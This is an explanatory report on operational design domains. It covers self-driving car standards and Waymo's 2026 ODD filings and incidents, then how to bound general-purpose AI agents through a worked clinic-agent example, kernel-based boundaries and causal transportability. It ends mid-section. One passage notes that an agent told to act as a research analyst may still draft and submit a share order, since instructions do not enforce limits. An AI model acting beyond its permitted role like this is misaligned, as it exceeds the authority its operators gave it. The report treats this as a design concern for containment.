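# Defining Bounded Operating Domains for General-Purpose AI Agents

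## Operating domains in self-driving cars and the problem of general-purpose agents

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed an automated driving system to operate, including the types of road, weather, locations and hours. The idea assumes that a vehicle can be safe in some conditions without being safe in all of them, and that its makers can specify those conditions in writing. Regulators rely on the written domain when they decide where a driverless car may carry passengers. It is much less clear whether the same approach would work for AI agents, which read ordinary language and act through software.

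The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, a driving automation standard from the engineering society SAE International. The 2021 edition, as quoted by ASAM, a standards association for automotive development and testing, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include the surroundings, geography and time of day, as well as the required presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. An ODD describes what the system was designed for, so it doesn't change when the weather does. A car designed only for dry roads is outside its ODD when it drives in snow.

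Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which Alphabet's robotaxi company filed in California in August, covers every type of road a taxi might need, from freeways to parking lots, at all speed limits and all hours. It includes all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. A map marks the permitted area. Other companies have worked within tighter limits. An older edition of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* lists WeRide as restricted to daytime driving in San Jose and Santa Clara, with a 50 mph limit. It lists Zoox as restricted to clear conditions, light rain and fog, with limits of 40 mph in one city and 45 mph in another.

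### What the domain is for

Designers need a defined domain so that they know what to build for. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* gives two examples of limits that belong in it: cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, and water or ice on the road affects stopping distances. Designers can remove such a limit through engineering or exclude the conditions from the ODD. Engineers often work next on the conditions they have excluded. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) reported that the company's cars already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that its engineers were working on snow. Widespread snow was still outside the domain in the August 2026 filing.

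The domain determines how much testers have to cover. In ISO 34503, the International Organization for Standardization (2023) asks developers to derive test scenarios from the ODD and then compare the full set of scenarios with the ODD to find gaps. A scenario adds behaviour to conditions, such as a cyclist swerving across a wet two-lane road at night, where the road and its conditions are part of the ODD. Some tests should be at or beyond the ODD's boundary, because developers also have to know that the system switches off when it should. ASAM adds that analysts should be able to work out how often each condition occurs and weight the test results accordingly. A car that failed only in fog would fail more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, even though its test results were the same.

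The vehicle itself uses its operating domain while driving to determine when to stop. Hawkins asks manufacturers to demonstrate that a car detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by entering a minimal risk condition, typically a controlled stop in a safe place. The general term for the safe condition a system enters when it leaves its operating domain is a fallback state. In its filing, Waymo commits to making its cars capable of reaching a minimal risk condition whenever they encounter conditions outside their operating parameters.

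A fallback state needs as much thought as the domain, since a stationary car can still cause harm. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a registry of incidents, describes a Waymo car that blocked traffic at a flooded San Francisco junction on 18 November 2026. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the company paused its Bay Area service five days later, before the next storms arrived. Waymo could keep its cars off the road because the storms were forecast, but a car that meets an unexpected flood has fewer options.

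### Conditions that a machine can check

Companies and regulators can now use several related standards to describe operating domains. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a taxonomy of driving conditions, PAS 1883, in 2020. ISO 34503 draws on that taxonomy, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard. ISO 34503 groups conditions into scenery (such as road surfaces and junctions), the environment (such as weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). ASAM (2025) added OpenODD, which specifies how to store a domain in files that a simulator or test program can read, and how to convert it between formats.

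Each condition in such a description, such as rainfall or speed, is an attribute. In an early version of OpenODD, ASAM required attributes to be measurable and verifiable, and the whole description to be readable by both machines and people. In the old Zoox entry, a speed of 40 mph meets this standard because an instrument gives the number, a tester can check it against the log, and a program can compare the two. "Light rain" fails until someone replaces it with a figure in millimetres per hour. ASAM also wants a sharp boundary, so that every attribute on the list falls either inside or outside the domain. It accepts that no list can be exhaustive, because the open road will always produce something that nobody wrote down, so a description can be complete only relative to the list in use.

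Waymo had this problem on freeways. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred its cars from every freeway in the state, although freeways were part of the approved domain. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break. Similar incursions in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, with the interim remedy of keeping them off freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three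 more on 9 November, all without a collision or injury.

The domain had been growing until the ban. Two weeks earlier, Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, described an expansion in areas from Los Angeles to Orlando. Operators and regulators revise an operating domain as evidence comes in.

In the November cut, the regulator and the company removed an entire type of road, although the trouble lay with closed lanes and police stops. Waymo's filing has no heading for temporary closures, but ISO's taxonomy has one for temporary structures on the road, so a more detailed domain was possible on paper. It would probably not have helped much, because a boundary is of practical use only where the system, or someone watching it, can tell whether the system is inside it. Software can keep a car off a freeway because the freeway is on the map. A lane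 that a work crew closed an hour ago may not be on any map, and a car that fails to recognise the closure also fails to recognise that it has left its domain.

### Agents with fixed tasks and agents without

Researchers have no standard definition of an agent, but here it means a language model connected to tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. At each step, the model either calls a tool, such as a booking system or a command line, or writes a reply. After a tool call, the model reads the tool's output along with the earlier text before it chooses the next step.

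Hong and colleagues then divide agents by the scope of their tasks. A general-purpose agent takes on an open-ended range of work with broadly useful tools. Claude Code, for example, can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. A domain-specific agent has a fixed set of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. An airline's reservations agent might be able to look up tickets and issue refunds, but not browse the web or run code. Both kinds of agent can use the same language model.

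Rules are much easier to write for an agent with a short list of tasks and tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% set no requirements for the agent's conduct. Another 24% set only loose goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. The few benchmarks with verifiable rules all concerned domain-specific agents. For example, one rule bars an airline agent from helping once the passenger has flown any part of the flight, which a program can look up. The review covers published benchmarks, not companies' internal rulebooks, which may be better. It also concerns how agents should behave more than where they should work. Still, it shows that the "light rain" problem is common in agent testing and worst where the tasks are open-ended.

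ISO treats the ODD of a fully automated car, level 5 on the SAE scale, as unlimited. A general-purpose agent is similarly open-ended, since users can type any request. Giving it an operating domain means reducing that generality by removing tools, narrowing its tasks or restricting where it runs. The restricted agent is only partly general-purpose, and for a hospital or a bank that may be the aim. However, users can still send it any request after its tools are restricted, and much of the difficulty remains there.

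### Moving an agent to a new place

A hypothetical clinic agent answers patients' messages, books appointments and passes urgent cases to a nurse. Its developer evaluated it at a city clinic, and a rural clinic now wants to deploy it.

The city clinic is the source setting, where someone evaluated the agent. The rural clinic is the target setting, where someone wants to deploy it. External validity is whether a finding holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. In this example, it is whether an agent that reliably picked out urgent messages in the city clinic would also do so in the rural one. Car engineers have a close equivalent of the target setting, which ISO calls the target operational domain: the conditions in which people will expect a system to operate. ISO warns that these may include conditions outside the ODD. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable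 to new environments", but still completes a validation process before it runs driverless cars in any new area.

The clinics have a harder job than Waymo, partly because instruments can measure rainfall and speed but not the urgency of a patient's message. A patient who writes that their chest has felt "a bit odd" since they started new tablets may be asking a routine question about side effects or describing the start of an emergency. The clinics could declare emergencies outside the agent's domain, but the agent would then have to recognise an emergency to know that it had reached the boundary, and recognising emergencies is a large part of the task. This is the same problem as the closed lane, except that it could arise in any message. Simple properties such as a message's language or length are easy to measure, but they are poor guides to urgency.

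The agent's own actions also affect what it encounters next. If it asks the patient a follow-up question, the answer becomes part of its input, and a differently worded question might have drawn a different answer. If it books the last appointment on Friday, the next patient finds a full calendar. A car's actions affect other drivers too, but much of an ODD consists of conditions that the car's behavior doesn't change, such as the weather. The messages an agent receives during testing depend partly on how that version of the agent behaved.

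Safe use also depends on the people around the agent. An urgent case is safe with the agent only if a nurse reads the alert in time, so the nurse's working hours matter as much as the software. If the rural clinic has no nurse on duty in the evening, a correct alert could sit unread until morning. The fallback state would also fail, because there would be no one to hand over to. Work on cars recognises conditions of this kind. Hawkins cites a proposal to include traffic laws, social norms and the availability of up-to-date infrastructure data in the ODD. However, traffic law is public and fairly uniform within a state, whereas the way a clinic handles its messages may exist only in the habits of its staff.

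Finally, ASAM wants an ODD definition to remain valid throughout a vehicle's lifetime, but developers replace language models far more often than owners replace cars, and the effect on behaviour can be large. When Hong and colleagues swapped GPT-4o for the newer GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, a benchmark that includes an airline agent, the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement fell from 52% to 20%. The first figure therefore did not describe the second agent, and an update could as easily make some kinds of case worse while the average improved. Waymo also updates its software, but it controls both the software and the fleet, so it can test a new version before installing it in the cars. A clinic that rents its agent from a supplier may be relying on test results for a model that the supplier has since replaced.

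## Writing down the conditions an agent is cleared for

People who write an operating domain for an agent have no agreed headings to start from, unlike engineers who write one for a car, who can use standard headings such as scenery, weather and traffic. Even in banking, where firms already run many agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) found no published standard for stating what an agent may do, in what context and with how much independence. Several groups have proposed their own headings, starting from the harm an agent could cause, the state of the world around it, the concerns of the people who will work with it, or the permissions it holds.

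### What belongs in a domain

The main argument for giving a general-purpose model a domain is that it has too many possible applications to assess them all. A risk assessor lists hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, and estimates how severe and how likely each one is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that this is "intractable" for a general model because each of its many applications brings its own risks. Khlaaf compared the problem with type certification in aviation, where regulators approve a particular design under specific airworthiness requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general. Similarly, assessors should examine a general model once for each intended use, without waiting for it to be evaluated on every conceivable task.

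Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, came to a similar view from the engineering of safety-critical systems. An assessor can predict the hazards of a medical advice system from its function and where people use it. Narrowing the function also removes some hazards. For example, a medical system does not need instructions for making chemical weapons, so it should be unable to get them from its language model.

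The comparison with aviation is imperfect because an aircraft's design limits what it can do. A certified crop sprayer can't start carrying 200 passengers, but a language model cleared for one use keeps its other abilities. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent can do, the role in its instructions, and the authority it holds. An agent instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to draw up a share order and request its execution. Instructions can steer the agent, but they don't enforce a limit. An assessment for one use is therefore valid only while something besides the instructions keeps the agent to that use.

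For each hazard, an assessor fills in all five of Khlaaf's headings: application, users and agents, vector, protected characteristics, and assets. The application is the field of use, such as health or law. Users and agents include the people whose data trained the model and any human reviewer, for whom Khlaaf lists nine possible roles. The vector is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data, source code or the interface. Protected characteristics include age, disability and language, and assets range from data to staff. In one of Khlaaf's examples, doctors use a skin cancer classifier on skin tones that its training images did not properly represent. The application is health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the likely effect is a missed cancer.

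This is a good way to find hazards. For example, it would prompt a clinic to ask about patients who write in a second language. But it doesn't produce a boundary, because no program could use a heading like "human health" to decide whether an agent may answer a particular message. Khlaaf also doesn't cover how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, which is an open problem for learned systems.

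Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, do define a boundary. They take the set of all world states that an agent could reach during deployment, and define the operating domain as a certified subset of it. Each state has five dimensions:

- physical, such as layout and obstacles
- perceptual, such as which sensors are working and what they can see
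- contextual, such as the time of day and who is present
- governance, such as who has authorised what
- social, such as privacy and restricted roles.

Existing work on operating domains covers the physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions. Bensalem and colleagues added governance and social conditions because an action can be possible without being legitimate. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when policy forbids it.

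A program estimates the current state and checks whether that state is inside the domain. The same estimate always gives the same result, so auditors can reconstruct the decision. Within the domain, another setting fixes the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The program blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way there, and allows the robot through a dim corridor only if it keeps to a speed limit.

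The definition suits a robot better than an agent that reads text. Much of what could go wrong for the robot is in the building, where sensors can detect it. For the clinic agent, most of what matters is in the patient's message, and none of the five dimensions covers what a request says. Bensalem and colleagues leave requests to a separate layer of checks, which runs before the program observes its environment. They also leave open how to show that a state deserves certification. Standard statistical bounds assume independent trials, but each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps.

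Neither scheme would reveal that the nurses at a particular clinic tend to read their alerts in one batch after lunch. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) starts with local facts like this. Evaluators interview the people who will use, oversee or be subject to a system, read the organisation's policies and logs, and turn what they learn into things that can be measured. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, makes context specification the first stage of an evaluation.

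Holmes and colleagues describe a hypothetical rail company that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. Managers ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and the evaluators turn this question into a measure of productivity. They also write down how harm might occur, for instance if recruiters under time pressure accept the top-ranked names by default. A laboratory test of the rankings could not reveal that habit, so someone has to watch recruiters at work.

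Context specification covers conditions that the other lists miss, but it produces an evaluation plan and does not set limits at which the tool must stop. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills to do it well, and that the internal documents it relies on are often incomplete or out of date.

The proposal by Hsu and colleagues, a working draft from September 2026, comes closest to a form that a clinic could fill in. Each profile covers a single deployment, meaning a particular version of a model with its tools, credentials and settings. It states how independently the agent acts (on a scale from T0 to T4), its operating domain, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. Actions fall into 12 classes, from reading data to moving money and creating further agents. The profile also lists what is out of scope and which changes would void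 it.

Each entry in a profile implies a test that the agent could fail. For an entry stating that a person approves every significant action, assessors read the approval log. If they find that reviewers accept everything by reflex, they rate the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The operating domain is the hardest part of a profile to transfer to other fields. Hsu and colleagues list 52 use cases in finance, and experts in other fields would have to write their own.

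### A domain for the clinic agent

These proposals can combine into five steps: choose the task, list the attributes, set a checkable limit for each, name the exclusions, and name the fallback state. The clinic agent, an invented example, illustrates each step.

The task has to be narrow enough for someone to list its hazards, and "helping patients" is too broad. The city clinic chooses the agent's three existing jobs, which are answering routine questions, handling appointments and alerting a nurse.

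Khlaaf's headings suggest attributes such as the patient's age and language, and those of Bensalem and colleagues suggest working hours and authority. A profile of the kind Hsu and colleagues propose would add the agent's tools and software version. Interviews supply the rest. For example, the receptionists at this clinic mention that relatives often send messages from a patient's account.

Setting the limits is harder, because much of what staff know is not in any document. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit constraints, which are written down, from implicit ones, which exist in professional judgement. A privacy law is an explicit constraint, while a receptionist's sense that patients who "don't want to bother anyone" often have something serious is implicit, and someone has to put it into words before software can use it. The paper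 also separates hard constraints, which the system must satisfy, from soft ones, which allow exceptions. Even explicit rules may need revision. When an audit office in the study used its existing assessment criteria with an AI model, the auditors found inconsistencies in the criteria and refined them.

The table gives the city clinic's domain. All of its entries are invented.

| Attribute | Limit | How the clinic can check it |
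|---|---|---|
| Channel | Typed messages through the patient portal, up to 2,000 characters, without attachments | Software |
| Language | English throughout | Software, with some errors on short or mixed messages |
| Patient | Registered at the clinic and aged 18 or over | Software, from the patient record |
| Tools | Read the calendar, book and cancel appointments, reply, alert a nurse | Software, through permissions |
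| Nurse cover | A nurse is signed in and has opened every alert in the past hour within 10 minutes | Software, from the logs |
| Version | Same model, instructions and tools as in the evaluation | Software, if the supplier discloses changes |
| Subject | The agent replies only to routine questions and requests for appointments | Judgement |
| Urgency | The agent replies only if the message shows no sign of an urgent problem, and otherwise alerts a nurse | Judgement |
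| Author | The patient, and nobody else using the account | Cannot be observed |
| Completeness | The message mentions every symptom that affects its urgency | Cannot be observed |

Software can check six of the ten attributes. The other four include urgency and completeness, which matter most for a patient's safety. A person or a model has to read the message to judge urgency, and may get it wrong. No reader can tell from the message alone what the patient left out.

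A limit that nobody can observe can't trigger a fallback, but it is still worth writing down because it records an assumption the clinic is making. The clinic can then try to rely less on that assumption, for example by having the agent ask who is writing or ask a standard question about other symptoms. Staff could also phone a sample of patients afterwards to find out how often the assumption was wrong.

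The entry for nurse cover shows how turning a judgement into a number can leave something out. The clinic wants an attentive nurse, but the logs only record that a nurse opened the alert. Hsu and colleagues describe a direct test of attention in which assessors occasionally insert a harmless but incorrect proposal and count how often reviewers catch it. The clinic could do the same with false alerts.

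The exclusions come next. In this example, they are dose changes, test results and anything about a child. Some of these are already outside the limits in the table, but listing them separately still helps testers write cases near the boundary, such as a patient who asks to double a dose halfway through booking an appointment. It also helps keep readers from assuming that an agent for "patient messages" handles test results.

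The fallback state depends on which condition is not met. If a message is in Spanish, the agent leaves that message for staff and continues with the others. If the supplier has changed the model, the clinic switches the agent off until someone tests the new version. In either case, the patient sees a fixed notice with a telephone number for emergencies.

On Hsu and colleagues' scale, a person takes over from a T3 agent at its request, while a T4 agent has to reach a tested safe state by itself. The clinic agent is at T3 during the day. In the evening no nurse can take over, so the agent has to be off unless the notice is safe enough by itself.

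### When people choose the wrong attributes

The clinic chose several of these attributes because its staff expect them to make messages harder or easier for the agent. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) object that learned systems may fail for different reasons. People describe driving conditions by features such as fog, rain and road layout, but an image classifier receives arrays of numbers, and the patterns that mislead it may not match anything in a human description. In one photograph, for example, the object detector YOLO v5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. Ryan and McDermid also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test vehicle's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

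Ryan and McDermid argue that more detail in the human description would at best "plug a few more holes" and might create false confidence. They propose that engineers use the description to design the system, then probe the trained model to find where it actually works. Gaps between the description and the results would show where to add safeguards and what to monitor. They say they are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal patterns into conditions that a safety engineer can recognise, and the gaps could change each time developers retrain the model.

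Their paper is about systems such as image classifiers, but the objection also applies to parts of the clinic's table. The clinic limits language and length because it expects both to predict the model's errors, and it could be wrong. The agent might handle Spanish well but miss an urgent symptom that comes after a long list of medicines. Nurse cover and tool permissions are different because they matter however well the model reads, and people are well placed to identify such conditions.

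One response to the objection is to derive the boundary from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center. They start with records of conditions that belong in the domain. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as speed and altitude. Around every point the method places a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. If a new situation is at distance *d* from a recorded point, measured in widths of that point's kernel, its score for that point is exp(−*d*²/2). The scores for all the points combine as follows:

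score = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ)

If a new situation scores 0.6 for one recorded point and 0.5 for the only other, its combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the domain if the combined score reaches a threshold.

Software sets the kernel widths from the distances between neighbouring records. It sets the threshold using held-out records, so that only a chosen share of similar conditions will be wrongly placed outside the domain. Engineers can also supply examples that must stay outside, and the software then narrows the most influential kernels until those examples score below a fixed cap.

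Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains with known shapes, such as a ring and a banana, and then on two components of a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. One component, with 622,110 recorded states, advises on vertical manoeuvres, and the other, with 385,925, advises on horizontal ones. For both components, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known domain. However, with the threshold set to exclude about 10% of conditions like those in the records, the method accepted only 59% of the test points inside the vertical component's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal component's. The records contained no states from large parts of either domain.

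When engineers excluded a region from the vertical component's domain, a simple boundary around the outermost points wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4%, and less than 1% once it had examples of what to exclude.

Christensen and colleagues point out that the boundary shows where the data are dense, which may not be where the system is safe. A dangerous condition that occurs often in the records will fall inside the boundary. The method therefore only partly answers Ryan and McDermid. It replaces the expert's guess about where the limits are, but people still choose which quantities to record, and the calculation doesn't use the model's errors.

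The method is harder to apply to text because it relies on distances between numbers. Two altitudes 50 feet apart are similar for most purposes. Software can turn messages into lists of numbers, but "the chest pain has gone" and "the chest pain hasn't gone" may get similar numbers even though they need opposite responses. Bensalem and colleagues note that similar wording can hide large differences in meaning, and that researchers still lack a suitable way to measure distance between the meanings that language models handle.

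The difficulty grows with the number of dimensions. In an artificial test with five dimensions and sparse data, Christensen and colleagues compared the calculated region with the true domain at a fixed threshold. The overlap was at most 3% with the default kernel widths and reached 59% with a different setting. A clinic might still use this method as an alarm for messages unlike any in the evaluation. It would probably flag a message in Polish, but it could easily miss an emergency described in ordinary words.

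### Dividing a domain into smaller ones

If a domain is too varied for one set of limits, designers can divide it. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposes doing this for a rule that keeps a car far enough behind the one in front to stop in time. In simplified form, the safe gap is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, plus its braking distance, minus that of the car in front.

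Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the rear car takes half a second to react, and the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the rear car can brake at 6, the safe gap is 10 + 33 − 25 = 18 metres. If ice reduces its braking to 1, the gap becomes 10 + 200 − 25 = 185 metres. If a single domain covered both dry roads and ice, the car would have to keep the 185-metre gap on dry roads too, and few people would want to use it.

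Koopman and colleagues therefore divide the operating conditions into small regions, called micro-ODDs, and prove the rule safe in each region where they can. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the region it is really in. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also giving each region its own backup system. In traffic, the backup might be radar with emergency braking, while on a highway it might be longer-range cameras and a system that reduces speed. A detector would identify the current region and select the right backup.

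The clinic could use one small domain for appointments and another for messages that mention symptoms. In the evening, the agent could then keep booking appointments and respond to any mention of symptoms with the fixed notice. If a single domain covered both and required a nurse, the clinic would have to turn the agent off completely in the evening.

Something would still have to sort the messages. Sorting patients' messages is harder than recognising the driving region, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is a fairly simple task that a system might manage without AI. For example, "Can I move Friday's appointment? I've been too breathless to drive" is a request about a booking and possibly an emergency. If the sorter sends 2 of every 100 symptom messages to the appointments domain, even perfect handling of symptoms elsewhere won't help those two patients. The clinic can reduce this risk by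 treating every doubtful message as a symptom message, but nurses will have more to read.

### Whether a general-purpose agent can have a single domain

Strictly speaking, a general-purpose agent can have a single domain that covers all its tasks, although Khlaaf's argument for one assessment per use suggests it can have only a separate domain for each. Bensalem and colleagues define a domain as a set of world states, so the domains for several tasks can be joined into one. Clearing the combined domain is difficult because tasks that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

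In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, although none of them could do all of this alone. A single agent with several tasks can cause similar problems. Suppose the clinic agent may look up a patient's appointments and may also reply to whoever is using that patient's account. Each permission seems reasonable, but together they could let the agent reveal a cancer appointment to a relative. The number of pairs also grows quickly as tasks are added. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, and the 52 use cases that Hsu and colleagues list would make 1,326, though few agents would cover them all.

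Evaluators could also define one domain by the mix of requests, such as "messages like those the clinic received last year", then sample from the mix and estimate an overall success rate. That rate might help with planning staff time, but it could hide a serious weakness. If 1 message in 200 is an emergency, an agent that mishandles every emergency and nothing else still succeeds 99.5% of the time. Hsu and colleagues guard against this by setting minimum safety requirements, and an agent that fails one gets no profile however well it does on average. Evaluators who set such requirements have to identify the dangerous tasks and test them separately, which is close to defining a domain for each task.

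A single domain is more realistic when it concerns what the agent can do. Hsu and colleagues consider the platforms on which banks and other firms build their own agents, including one at Stripe where agents have access to more than a thousand skills and tools. They call such a platform's domain "open by construction" and argue that one ordinary profile for all of it would be too broad to mean anything.

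They propose a baseline profile for the platform instead. It sets a ceiling on autonomy, blocks certain actions in software, and prevents each session from accessing data outside its authorised context. These limits apply to every agent on the platform, whatever its task, and a single counterexample would disprove this. The baseline covers only containment, not how well any agent does its work.

Containment is also easier with some tools than with others. Permission to book appointments covers a narrow set of actions, while command-line access might let an agent read one file or delete a database. A single domain for an agent with command-line access has to specify whether the agent may use the command line and limit what it can reach through it.

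A general-purpose agent therefore needs a separate domain for each task to describe where it performs well, but one set of containment limits can cover every task. The clinic could state that the agent cannot change a prescription or open another patient's record, whatever a message says. Software can enforce those limits without understanding the message. However, they would not protect a patient with chest pain who receives a reassuring reply about side effects, because the agent is allowed to send replies.

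## Deciding whether a result can be carried from one setting to another

A written operating domain specifies where an agent may work, but the test results behind it often come from other settings. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of a test as part of the claim that the test supports, so anyone who extends the claim to new users or a new environment needs further evidence. That evidence is hard to get for open-ended use of a language model, because the model's replies affect its later inputs. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a benchmark average has no defensible meaning for such use unless someone can justify the assumptions that link the tests to future conversations. A bounded workflow, with stated tasks, populations, languages and tools, may make those assumptions reasonable.

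Medicine and the social sciences have had this problem for much longer. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, call it the "transportation" problem. They say that a treatment's success in one situation is "exceedingly weak evidence" that it will work the same way elsewhere.

Researchers have usually approached this question by listing threats to external validity, the things that could go wrong when a result is applied in a new place. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, looked instead for assumptions that would permit the transfer if true. They suspected that researchers avoid stating such assumptions because doing so invites criticism, whereas listing threats looks prudent. Their theory concerns transportability, which is whether a result for the target setting can be computed from experiments in the source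 setting, observations in the target setting, and stated assumptions about how the two settings differ.

*Switching Contexts* (Marshall, Thayaparan and colleagues, 2021) uses "transportability" more loosely, to mean a language system's score in a new domain divided by its score in the original one. A Stanford tool that finds names in text scored 88.8 on test data from its original domain and 47.1 on Twitter posts, a ratio of 0.53. Calculating this ratio requires testing the system in the new domain, whereas Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to know what could be concluded before anyone runs the experiment there.

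### Causal diagrams and interventions

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An analyst who draws no arrow from Z to Y is assuming that changing Z would not change Y as long as Y's direct causes stayed the same.

The diagram helps separate what people observe from what would happen if they intervened. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where X happened to equal x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone set X to x in every case. The do-operator represents this intervention by deleting every arrow into X, since X's usual causes no longer decide its value.

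*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that sends each query to one of several language models and tends to send harder queries to a larger model. The larger model may then do worse in the logs, even if it would do better on the same queries. Query difficulty is a confounder because it affects both the choice of model and the outcome. If developers assigned queries to models at random, difficulty would no longer affect the choice, and they could estimate P(y | do(x)) directly.

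Analysts also need to know when information about one variable says something about another. In a causal diagram, this requires an open path between them, where a path is a series of arrows in any direction. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that have the same value of it, and this can open or close a path:

- In a chain, A → B → C, conditioning on B blocks the path.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, conditioning on B also blocks the path.
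- In a collision, A → B ← C, the path starts out blocked, and conditioning on B or on an effect of B opens it.

The rule for collisions is the least intuitive. Two coin tosses are independent, but once someone is told that at least one coin landed tails and sees heads on one, they know the other is tails. The report of tails is a common effect of the two tosses, and conditioning on it makes them dependent.

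### Marking where two settings differ

A selection diagram is a causal diagram with extra nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ between the source and target settings. A mechanism is the process that determines a variable's value from its causes. Pearl and Bareinboim draw these nodes as squares labeled S. If the people in two cities differ in age, an S node points to age. If people of the same age might also respond differently to a treatment in the two cities, another S node points to the outcome.

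An analyst who leaves out an S node assumes that both settings share that mechanism, even if they never considered whether it differs. An analyst who has checked that two hospitals treat patients in the same way would draw the same diagram as one who never thought about it. Adding an S node is the cautious choice, because it means only that the settings may differ. But an analyst who adds one to every variable assumes no shared mechanisms, so nothing from the source experiments can be used in the target.

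### Three cases from Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the theory with an example. Researchers have tested a treatment in a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where they can observe people but have not run a trial. X is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and an asterisk marks a probability in New York. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

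In the simplest case, Z is age, and New Yorkers are older. The trial finds that 80% of younger people and 40% of older people recover when treated. Half the population of Los Angeles is younger, so 60% would recover there if everyone received the treatment. In New York only a quarter is younger. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the New York figure is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. In general:

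P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

This is a transport formula, an equation that combines source and target data into an estimate for the target. It weights the Los Angeles trial result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Demographers have made this kind of adjustment for more than a century. It is valid here because the selection diagram has an S node pointing to age and none pointing to recovery.

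Now suppose that nobody recorded age and Z is a test of language skill. In Los Angeles, 20% of younger people and 80% of older people score high. Skill does not affect recovery, but it is a proxy for age, which does. The trial therefore finds that 48% of high scorers and 72% of low scorers recover. Half of the people in Los Angeles score high, compared with 65% in New York. The right estimate depends on why the two cities' scores differ.

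| Why New York has more high scorers | Correct method | Recovery if all New Yorkers were treated |
|---|---|---|
| The cities have the same age mix, but younger New Yorkers score high more often (50%, not 20%) | Use the Los Angeles rate unchanged | 60% |
| New Yorkers are older, and skill depends on age in the same way in both cities | Reweight by age, which nobody recorded | 50% |
| Skill is not a proxy after all: it affects recovery itself, as age did in the first case | Reweight by skill | 56% |

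The trial results and the New York test scores are the same in every row. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that, in general, any pattern in treatment, outcome and skill that could arise when skill is a proxy could also arise when skill itself affects recovery. More data on those three variables therefore can't settle which formula to use without knowledge of how the scores come about.

Reweighting by skill goes wrong in the table's first row because people with the same score differ in age between the two cities. Among high scorers, 20% are younger in Los Angeles, compared with 38% in New York. Since age affects recovery, high scorers in New York would do better than those in Los Angeles, so the trial's 48% does not apply to New York's high scorers.

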